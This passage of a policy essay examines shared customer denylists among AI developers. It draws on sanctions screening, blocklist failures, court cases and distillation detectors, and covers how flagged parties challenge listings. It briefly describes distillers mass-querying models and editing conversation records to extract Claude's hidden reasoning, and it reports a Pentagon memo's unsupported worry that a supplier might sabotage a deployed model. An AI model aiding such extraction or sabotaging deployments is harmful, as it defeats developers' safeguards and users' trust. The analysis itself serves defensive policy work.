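Copied labels add no evidence. If developer B closes an account only because developer A warned it, and then reports the closure, developer C sees two reports based on one detector. The odds stay at 1 to 10.5 no matter how many developers repeat the label. When Anthropic cited corroboration from other companies in February, it did not specify whether those companies had noticed the activity before hearing about it from Anthropic.

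A shared denylist can increase the damage further if any member can add an entry alone. Suppose five developers serve the same 10 million customers and have independent detectors. Each wrongly flags about 10,000 customers, so about 50,000 people lose access to one developer. If all five developers act on every flag, those people lose access to all five, and wrongful refusals rise from about 50,000 to 250,000. The developers would catch practically all malicious customers, but only 2 percent of the people they refused would be malicious.

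### Name matching in sanctions screening

Banks have the same problem when they screen customers against sanctions lists. According to Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening*, 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false, and analysts typically spend 5 to 20 minutes on each. Davies is a consultancy that promotes a second round of screening, so these are industry estimates rather than a regulator's measurements. Most alerts can be false even when few customers are wrongly flagged. The detector in the example above wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, but 91 percent of its flags are false. At 5 to 20 minutes each, reviewing all its flags would take about 900 to 3,650 hours.

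Weak identifiers cause many of the false alerts. According to Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening Whitepaper* (2026), missing dates of birth and inconsistent spellings force software to match too broadly. Osterrieder's lecture notes on sanctions screening (2026) describe an analyst who clears 300 alerts a day. An eight-hour day leaves about a minute and a half for each, which is far less than Davies' estimate and hardly enough to investigate anything. Osterrieder also notes that banks sometimes refuse all payments between certain countries rather than check each one. AI developers could likewise refuse every reseller or every customer from a particular country if individual checks cost more than the business was worth.

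The best-documented case of name-only matching is the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, which stated that his name matched one on the Treasury's sanctions list. A salesman refused to sell him the car, saying his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it.

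TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, so a correct entry could produce an alert for anyone who shared the listed person's name. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses over about seven months. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

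The Supreme Court then held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 people could sue for damages over the matching. It compared an alert that TransUnion had never sent out to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. The Court considered the harm of being called a potential terrorist close to that of being called a terrorist, even though TransUnion's label, "potential match", was not technically false.

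If an AI developer's records wrongly cast suspicion on a customer, the mistake may become a legal injury once the developer shares it, and the word "potential" may not protect the developer. The ruling concerned a federal law on credit reports, however, so someone wrongly named by an AI developer might need a different legal claim.

### The entry that disrupted Wikipedia

In December 2008 a member of the public reported a Wikipedia article to the Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps the British blocklist of web addresses containing child sexual abuse images. The article was about an album by the rock band Scorpions and showed the cover, a picture of a naked girl. The foundation judged the image indecent and added the addresses of the article and the image page to its list.

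Internet providers began to apply the entry on 5 December. *The IWF Blocking List* (Clayton, 2009) explains why it affected far more than one article. Providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies, intermediary computers that compared each requested page with the list. About 95 percent of British users therefore appeared to come from fewer than a dozen internet addresses. Wikipedia bars vandals who edit without an account by internet address, so barring one vandal now barred everyone behind the same proxy. Anonymous editing from Britain soon became impossible, and people behind a barred address could not create accounts.

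The foundation removed the entry on 9 December, citing the image's age and wide availability (York, 2008, *IWF Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting in UK*). Its review had still found the image potentially illegal (MarkJ, 2008, *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block*), so the entry was defensible under the foundation's own criteria. The foundation erred by ignoring the context, and the providers' proxies then affected people who had never opened the article. *IWF does U-turn on Wikipedia porn blacklist* (IT Pro, 2008) quotes the foundation's admission that its attempt to make such images less available had "the opposite effect".

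Providers also applied the entry inconsistently. Some systems treated capital and lowercase letters in a web address as different and others did not, so customers of different companies could open different pages. Clayton reports that Wikipedia remained blocked in some places for some time after the foundation removed the entry. A correction to a shared AI list would also take effect late in some places if members kept their own copies and updated them at different times.

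An entry can also be too broad. Clayton found that about a quarter of the list's entries were pages on legitimate hosting services, so blocking whole sites would have cut off many lawful pages. An AI list that named a reseller or a university's internet address, instead of particular accounts, would also block legitimate users.

### A correct match and a wrongful ban

In July 2025 Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an independent app developer, after its software detected child sexual abuse material in his Google Drive. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Russo was using NudeNet, a public dataset, to test an app for detecting nude images, and had unpacked it in his Drive. He believed the dataset contained only images of adults.

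Google had found real abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* later reported that nearly 680 of the dataset's more than 700,000 images, about one in a thousand, were known or suspected abusive images of minors. Nobody could reasonably expect Russo to find them by looking through the files.

The matching had worked, but Google treated the match as evidence of intent. Russo lost a Gmail account he had used for 14 years and the services that ran his apps and showed their ads. He told Google where the images came from, but it rejected two appeals. Google restored the account only after 404 Media asked about it, and conceded that its review should have found the upload "non-malicious".

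Russo had also reported the dataset to child-protection organisations, which led to its removal from the site that had distributed it since June 2019. The Canadian centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. If companies had shared a rule to exclude anyone holding a copy, they could have shut out many researchers at once and would have discouraged people from reporting what they found. A shared list of image hashes therefore needs a way for people to report a contaminated dataset without losing their accounts.

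### Telling distillation from ordinary use

A distiller's prompts are often the same as anyone else's, unlike abuse images, which are illegal in themselves. In an example from Anthropic's February post, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of legitimate customers could have written that prompt, so only its repetition across many accounts reveals a distiller.

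The number of queries alone is a poor indicator of distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's reported use of Claude, about 150,000 exchanges, as "quite small". A customer-service assistant that handled 80,000 exchanges a day would pass that total in two days. The query patterns in the two bills on model extraction also do not reliably separate distillers from evaluators.

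*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that compares batches of 1,500 queries with earlier harmless traffic to see whether their topics differ. In laboratory tests, it wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of harmless batches, while six other methods flagged 7 to 17 percent. At the 0.3 percent rate, a customer who sent one harmless batch a week would have about a one-in-seven chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the errors were independent.

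Real traffic is harder to judge. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the same type of test to logs of ordinary people's conversations with a chatbot. The test was meant to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of weeks without an attack, but it did so in 11.6 percent. Khilar's own detector met the target, at 0.7 percent. But when three or ten accounts worked through a standard set of school mathematics questions, as an evaluation firm might, that detector raised an alarm in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation.

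A low average can therefore hide a very high error rate for one group of legitimate users. The logs came from consumers, so the average might be higher for business customers, who run more evaluations. Short tests can also mislead. Khilar points out that 24 weeks without a false alarm are consistent with a true rate of about 12 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms.

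Anthropic has reported a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent for the classifiers that block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At a rate just under 0.1 percent, the classifiers would block nearly 1,000 of every million harmless requests, and Anthropic may still charge for a blocked request.

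This figure does not measure mistaken account bans. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. A wrongful ban could stop a company's product from working, whereas a customer whose request is wrongly blocked loses only one answer. Anyone who shares details of banned accounts should therefore measure how many bans were mistaken, for example by having analysts investigate a random sample from scratch.

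Some legitimate users are more likely than others to be mistaken for distillers, because students and researchers run repetitive experiments and startups may suddenly increase their use. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because distillers most often exploited those routes to open fraudulent accounts. These checks are reasonable, provided that belonging to one of these groups does not itself count as evidence of distillation.

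### Designing entries to limit errors

Developers can avoid many of these mistakes by sharing a signal, such as a payment pattern or a repeated prompt, and letting each recipient decide what it means. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement within one company. A classifier that uses little compute examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. Because the first classifier does not refuse anyone, a higher false positive rate is acceptable. A match with a shared list could likewise lead to a closer check. However, developers would duplicate some of each other's work, and a small company without analysts might refuse everyone who matched.

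Attaching evidence to each entry helps recipients find mistakes, but it can expose detection methods and customers' data. At a minimum, each entry should include who first detected the activity and whether later reports rest on separate evidence. This would take little effort and keep recipients from mistaking a copied label for confirmation.

Confidence scores need similar care because they do not transfer well between companies. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, an account flagged by the detector in the first example has a 9 percent chance of being malicious. If one in 1,000 is malicious, the chance is about 49 percent. Developers should therefore share the detector's catch rate and false-flag rate so each recipient can calculate the probability for its own customers. They would first have to measure those rates, which takes time and many confirmed cases.

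Graded labels can separate unusual traffic from confirmed use of a false identity. But the salesman in the Ramirez case treated a name match as proof, and a busy compliance officer might treat the lowest grade the same way. The list's rules should therefore forbid members to refuse a customer on the lowest grade alone. The drawback is that some real distillers would keep their access while members looked for more evidence.

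How soon an entry should expire depends on what it identifies. Suppose 2 percent of listed internet addresses pass to a new user each week. About 8 percent of the entries would point to the wrong person after four weeks, and about 41 percent after six months. A four-week limit would prevent most of these errors, but analysts would have to keep renewing entries for active campaigns, and a distiller could wait for an entry to expire.

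Human review is expensive, but it can help even when reviewers make mistakes. In the first example, suppose reviewers confirm 90 percent of the flagged malicious accounts and wrongly confirm 2 percent of the flagged innocent ones. The list would then contain 855 malicious accounts and about 200 innocent ones, so 81 percent of entries would be right instead of 9 percent. Reviewers should reach their own conclusion before seeing anyone else's verdict, because otherwise they may just copy it. They also need enough time, and the authority to clear an account when the match is correct but harmless, as it was for Russo.

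### When missing someone is worse

All these safeguards let some malicious users through. In the first example, requiring a second independent flag spares almost 10,000 innocent accounts but misses about 48 more malicious ones, or one for every 210 innocent accounts spared. The requirement is worthwhile unless missing a malicious account does more than 210 times as much harm as refusing an innocent one.

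Distillation will rarely reach that ratio, because each account in a network of thousands supplies only a little of the data. Developers can also make stolen answers less useful without deciding who is a distiller. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that its new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. One method stops new accounts from editing Claude's record of a conversation, which distillers had done to extract its hidden reasoning. 许 notes that some legitimate developers had to update their software as a result, but nobody had to accuse them of distillation.

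The ratio could be far above 210 for someone seeking help to make a pandemic virus. A developer should then act on a single weak flag, but it can refuse the dangerous request or pause help with biology without closing the account. A wrongly flagged scientist would lose a day's work instead of access to every major model.

To decide how strict a list should be, developers have to estimate how much a refusal would reduce the danger as well as how much harm is possible. If they considered only the possible harm, a large enough disaster would seem to justify refusing almost anyone. Refusing a customer achieves little if an open-weight model gives the same answer, and it can increase the danger if the customer is developing a vaccine. A shared entry should need stronger evidence than a temporary refusal because it lasts longer and other developers may act on it without seeing the original request.

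## Challenging an entry and getting off a list

Even a careful list will sometimes name the wrong person or company. To get the mistake corrected, they need:

- notice of the entry, ideally before it takes effect;
- the reasons for it;
- enough of the evidence to answer it;
- a decision by someone other than the officials who made the entry;
- a deadline for that decision;
- correction of every copy of the list.

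None of the processes in the table offers all six.

| List | Notice before listing | Evidence the listed party can see | Who decides on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Al-Qaida list, before 2009 | No | None | The committee that made the entry |
| UN Al-Qaida list, now | No | A summary | The same committee, on an independent Ombudsperson's advice |
| US no-fly list | No | Sometimes an unclassified summary, for US citizens and permanent residents | The Transportation Security Administration |
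| Entity List | No | No right to see any | The committee that made the entry |
| 1260H list | Usually required since an August 2026 ruling | The unclassified part | The Pentagon, subject to review by a court |
| Private databases | No | Individuals in the EU and UK can request their own data | The database's owner |

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida, and governments froze his assets. The committee showed him no evidence. He could not apply for removal himself at the time, so a government had to take up his case, and all 15 committee members had to agree to remove him.

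Kadi sued in the EU's courts because the EU had copied the UN entry into its own law. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's version because the EU had given him no chance to answer the case against him. The EU then sent him a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list. He won again in July 2013, when the court held that officials must be able to support at least one sufficient reason with evidence. The UN had removed him in October 2012, 11 years after listing him. The EU lost because it could not justify an entry it had copied from the UN, and an AI developer that copies names from a shared list could be in the same position.

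Partly in response to such rulings, the Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson in December 2009. A listed person can now apply directly to the Ombudsperson for removal. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, discusses the case with the applicant and recommends whether to keep the entry. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

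By 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases this way and granted 71 of the requests, according to the UN Ombudsperson (2024). An earlier report by the UN Ombudsperson shows that the first 70 successful requests removed 65 people and 28 entities. The 70 percent success rate is not a measure of how much of the list was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also considers whether an entry is justified today, so someone who has since left Al-Qaida can succeed. The process is slow, handling about seven cases a year. It also depends on what governments choose to disclose and does not cover the UN's other sanctions lists.

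### A form filled in the wrong way round

In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, as she tried to board a flight. Two months earlier, an FBI agent had nominated her for the no-fly list because he misread a form that told him to mark the watchlists she should *not* be on.

Officials let her fly home the next day but soon revoked her visa, and she could not return. The government would not confirm that she had been on a list. She sued in 2006, and the agent discovered his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013. In January 2014, nine years after the arrest, Judge William Alsup ordered the government to trace the error through its databases and correct every record it had affected.

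She was able to board a plane a day later, but the suspicion had already spread to other agencies' records. The operator of a shared AI list should therefore record who received each entry and require every recipient to confirm that they have deleted it once it is withdrawn. Otherwise, a developer could clear a customer while the developer's cloud provider continued to refuse them.

Since 2015 the government has told US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the no-fly list if they complain. Foreigners in Ibrahim's position still do not have this right. Taking someone off the list does not necessarily end their lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, could continue his case because the government had failed to show that it would not list him again.

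### Getting off the Entity List

A company on the Entity List can ask the committee that listed it to reconsider, but removal takes a unanimous vote and the regulations provide no further appeal. Going to court is also difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials had no power to act at all. A subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong textile company, made the second argument after it was listed over forced labour, but an appeals court rejected it in 2022.

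Changing the conduct that led to the listing can work better. The Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a maker of network-monitoring equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for censorship and surveillance. It removed the company that October, after Sandvine had replaced its leadership and begun to withdraw from undemocratic countries. An AI developer could similarly offer to end its military contracts. This approach doesn't help a company that officials listed because they confused it with another.

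### The Pentagon's list in court

Companies have had more success against the Pentagon. In January 2021 it put the phone maker Xiaomi on the predecessor to the 1260H list, a listing that would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon cited Xiaomi's spending on 5G and AI, and a state award to its founder for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation in March. He noted that about 500 other entrepreneurs had received the award, including makers of infant formula, and that consumer products commonly use 5G and AI. The Pentagon agreed to drop the case, and Xiaomi was off the list by the end of May.

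The lidar maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI then lost similar cases in 2025. In August 2026 an appeals court reversed the decision against Hesai and part of the one against DJI. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon must tell a company that it intends to list it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Companies have this right because being listed damages their reputation and automatically excludes them from some government contracts. Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the outcome.

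Hesai stayed on the list after its victory because the court sent the case back to the Pentagon without cancelling the entry, as Xiao (2026) explains in *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*. A company can therefore win its case and remain ineligible for contracts while officials repeat the process.

DJI lost on the same constitutional question four days before Hesai won. It had argued only that the listing largely shut it out of its business, which was implausible for the world's leading drone maker. DJI forfeited the argument about government contracts by not making it (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*).

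The court also accepted thin evidence that DJI was receiving Chinese state support. The Pentagon relied mainly on a news article about the benefits available to 1,636 recognized technology centres, including DJI. But the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the court ruled that the lower court could not uphold that finding on the public record alone. DJI stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

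The biotech company WuXi AppTec got further because the Pentagon had made a plain factual mistake. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) reports Chief Judge James Boasberg's finding that officials had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. A $100 million fund that puts 5 percent of its money into a company worth $50 billion, for example, owns only 0.01 percent of that company.

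Boasberg suspended WuXi's designation on 7 August, two months after the listing. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon removed the company in November "without prejudice to relisting". If officials had shown WuXi the ownership figure in May, the company could probably have corrected it within days.

More cases are pending. Alibaba won temporary relief in July from a lobbying restriction that comes with the listing, and the memory-chip maker CXMT sued in late August, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon had briefly taken CXMT off the list in February and put it back in June, according to Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026).

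### Anthropic's two cases

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

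On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk under two different laws on 3 March.

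Anthropic challenged one designation in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, dated 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and exceeded its legal authority. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

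The main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. Lin concluded that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if asked. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it.

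Lin overturned the designation instead of leaving it in place, as in Hesai's case, because the errors went beyond procedure. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The label had affected other customers before the judge first suspended it in March. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Government lawyers told the court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But Hegseth's announcement had barred all business with Anthropic, and few customers could have known that the formal order was much narrower.

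The second designation was based on a 2018 procurement security law. A company has 60 days to challenge such an order in the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April that court refused to pause the designation. It said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a pause would have judges managing military procurement during an active conflict (MeriTalk).

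On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control, whatever the motive. Under that reading, openly enforcing a contractual restriction could count as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion.

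The majority's reading applies the same label to a hidden back door and to a contract term that both sides can read. The majority has a point that a commander needs software to work, whatever a supplier's reason for limiting it, but anyone who copied the designation onto another list would learn very little from it about the actual risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The 2018 law normally requires both before an exclusion but lets officials act first in urgent national security cases. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed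 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case. Until the full court intervenes, the second designation remains in force despite the California ruling.

### Removal under the AI bills

The No Adversarial AI Act has a narrow removal procedure. The owner must first certify that no foreign adversary developed the AI. Under the U.S. Senate text, the council that keeps the list must then certify the same thing, and even then it "may" remove the entry but is not required to. The bill sets no deadline and provides no independent reviewer.

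Evidence that a model is safe would not get it off a list based on origin. If Alibaba published every detail of a Qwen model and ten laboratories found it harmless, the model would stay listed because it is Chinese. An American company running the model could not apply to have it removed, because only the owner can. Such a list gives developers no reason to make a listed model safer.

The bills on model extraction offer even less recourse. The Senate's BLADE Act has no removal procedure of its own, and the House bill's five-year limit on publication helps an innocent company only after the five years have passed. A company could still use the ordinary procedures for the Entity List and the Treasury's asset freezes. But the Senate bill makes the Entity List entry compulsory, so it is unclear whether the committee could remove a company while the finding against it stood.

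A court might apply the reasoning in *Hesai* and require officials to disclose their unclassified evidence before listing a company. But the Senate bill forbids officials to disclose a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, and logs of suspicious queries could be both unclassified and confidential. Congress could avoid this conflict by requiring developers who report an attack to supply a summary that officials can show to the accused.

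Many targets could not challenge a listing on constitutional grounds. The 1260H list covers only companies that operate in the United States, and operating there helps them claim due process rights. A Chinese laboratory with no American business or property might have no such rights, so the bill would have to provide any right to reply.

### When the list is private

Constitutional rights generally do not bind private companies, so someone on a list run by AI developers would have to rely on contract, defamation or data-protection law.

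The best-known example is the Finsbury Park Mosque in London, whose account HSBC closed in 2014, saying only that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite". The mosque later learned that World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, had put it in its terrorism category. The profile relied on the mosque's past under the extremist preacher Abu Hamza, although new trustees had taken over in 2005. The mosque sued Thomson Reuters, which then owned the database, for libel. In February 2017 the company apologized and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs.

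The settlement corrected the record but didn't require any bank to accept the mosque as a customer again. It also didn't establish that World-Check had caused HSBC's decision, since HSBC never gave a fuller reason. A startup that loses access to several AI models could find it just as hard to prove that a shared entry was the cause.

Contract claims are often weak because terms of service usually let a developer suspend accounts on suspicion, and they usually limit its liability if it is wrong. Defamation claims require a false and damaging statement, and the law often protects warnings shared in good faith with people who have a legitimate interest in them.

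Data-protection law comes closer to a proper removal process. Under EU and UK law, people can generally see the data a company holds about them and have errors corrected. The company must also tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Such notice would have helped Ibrahim more than removal from a single list did. But only individuals have these rights, so a startup could not use them, even though a researcher it employs could. AI developers could give companies the same rights in the rules of any shared list.

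### Does notice help people evade a list?

Governments object that warning a target gives it time to hide assets or ownership, and that disclosing evidence can expose informants and detection methods. The first danger is clearest for asset freezes, because the target can empty a bank account in minutes. Advance notice can also weaken export controls. When the United States tightened its chip rules against Huawei in May 2020, it allowed shipments of chips already in production for another 120 days, and the company used the time to stockpile chips.

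Judges already make exceptions for such cases, but they expect a specific explanation. The Pentagon argued that companies might spin off assets or conceal their owners if it warned them. The court was not persuaded in Hesai's case, because the company was publicly traded and already on the list. A 1260H listing also does not freeze assets, so giving a few weeks' notice does the government little harm.

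When speed matters, officials can act first and hold the review soon afterwards. An AI developer that detects distillation should suspend the account at once, because waiting for a reply would let the copying continue. It can still hear the customer's side before sharing the name with other developers, because sharing is rarely as urgent.

Secret evidence is harder to deal with. In DJI's case, a judge can read the classified material, but the company cannot answer it. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, although they usually cannot discuss it with that party afterwards. An AI list could similarly let an independent reviewer examine the full logs while the customer sees only the accusation, the dates and the kind of activity. A testing firm could then produce its contract for work on those dates without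 learning how the developer had spotted its accounts.

Distillers might also flood the appeals process or use it to learn how they were detected. At 20 minutes per appeal, reviewers would have needed 8,000 hours to handle one from each of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February. Requiring a verified identity and combining appeals from linked accounts would remove most of that work. Some honest customers would struggle to provide the documents, but they would at least have a way to appeal.

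## Enforcement and evasion

Listing a party has no effect until a supplier refuses to provide what that party wants. Private companies do most of this enforcement, and each kind of company sees a different part of a customer's activity.

### Who can apply a list

| Who checks | What it can see | What it can stop | Who is liable for a miss under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Accounts, payments, prompts and answers | Use of a closed model | The provider, if the customer is on the SDN list; usually nobody, if it is only on the Entity List |
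| Cloud company | Who pays, and how many chips they use for how long | Computing, at any moment | The company, for sanctioned customers and, since November 2026, for some uses of exported chips |
| Model-hosting site | Uploaded files and the accounts behind them | New downloads from its own site | Unsettled; export controls mostly exempt published files |
| App store | The app's developer and its downloads | New installations and updates | The store, where a specific law says so |
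| Payment firm | Payer, payee and amount | Paid access, but not free downloads | The firm, even for an honest mistake about a sanctioned party |
| Government buyer | What suppliers certify | Its own purchases and its contractors' use | The supplier, if it knowingly certifies something false |

A model provider sees the most but has one of the weakest legal duties to check. Payment firms, which have a much stronger duty, see very little. For example, if a listed developer buys access through a reseller, the developer's bank sees only a payment to the reseller.

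App stores can quickly restrict an app across a whole country, but this mainly affects new users. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea at the privacy regulator's urging. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Under the 2024 US law against TikTok, app stores and hosting companies that didn't comply could be fined up to $5,000 per user.

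The largest recent US penalties have been against companies that sell physical goods or chip-design software. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence, a chip-design software company that pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. The Bureau of Industry and Security said Cadence had "reason to know" that one of its customers was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. A simple name check would have cleared the customer, but Cadence was liable because it had other grounds for suspicion.

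Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. It had moved some assembly of chipmaking equipment to South Korea after a customer joined the Entity List, and its staff then applied the wrong legal test to the finished machines. Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million because products that its German subsidiaries made with American technology went to Huawei. The bureau blamed a compliance team without enough expertise or resources. Since companies this large get the rules wrong, a small AI firm with no export lawyer may well refuse every customer who looks risky.

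### Customer identification for cloud computing

Banks must establish who a customer is before opening an account, a practice known as "know your customer". In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing. A provider would verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government.

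Cloud companies can estimate how much computing a customer uses without reading the customer's data, because they bill by the chip-hour. A customer who rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, or roughly 10^24 operations at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. The provider can also cut off access at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip after export. Egan and Heim preferred this approach to banning Chinese customers from the cloud altogether, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China towards other suppliers.

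Identification is harder for companies that sell answers from a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that customers who train models are usually large and commit to long jobs, while a model provider handles a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. A full identity check on every user would be expensive and intrusive. A provider could check only heavy users, but a distiller can avoid looking like one by spreading its work over thousands of accounts.

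The United States has proposed customer identification but has not made it a general requirement. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account and while they kept it. The draft also covered foreign resellers and would have let the government restrict malicious users' access, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted.

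Two bills take other approaches. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences for remote use of controlled technology and penalize violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)). A provider might hesitate to report a customer worth millions of dollars a year. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing them.

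The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access already makes some providers investigate their customers, because the licence requirement depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together the computing in linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

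The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that have never left the United States. A Chinese company renting a data centre in Virginia would fall under the Remote Access Security Act instead.

### Ownership rules

Without an ownership rule, a list of companies does not cover their subsidiaries. Suppose one listed company owns 25 percent of firm X, and two others own 30 percent and 25 percent of firm Y.

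| | 20% rule | 50% rule, each owner counted separately | 50% rule, holdings added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X (25%) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Firm Y (30% + 25%) | Caught | Not caught | Caught |

If a sanctioned company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a laboratory, the sanctioned company's economic stake in the laboratory is only 25 percent. The Treasury's 50 percent rule still covers the laboratory, because it treats the holding company itself as a sanctioned party.

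The Commerce Department borrowed the Treasury's approach in its Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025. Until then, Entity List restrictions had applied only to the names and addresses on the list. The new rule extended them to foreign companies in which listed parties together owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. It applied the same ownership threshold to the Military End User List and to some parties on the SDN list.

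On 10 November 2025, the department suspended the rule for a year in response to trade negotiations with China. Shortly before the rule was due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The bureau gave no reason in its notice. For now, an unlisted subsidiary can buy many goods that its listed parent cannot, as long as the goods don't go on to the parent.

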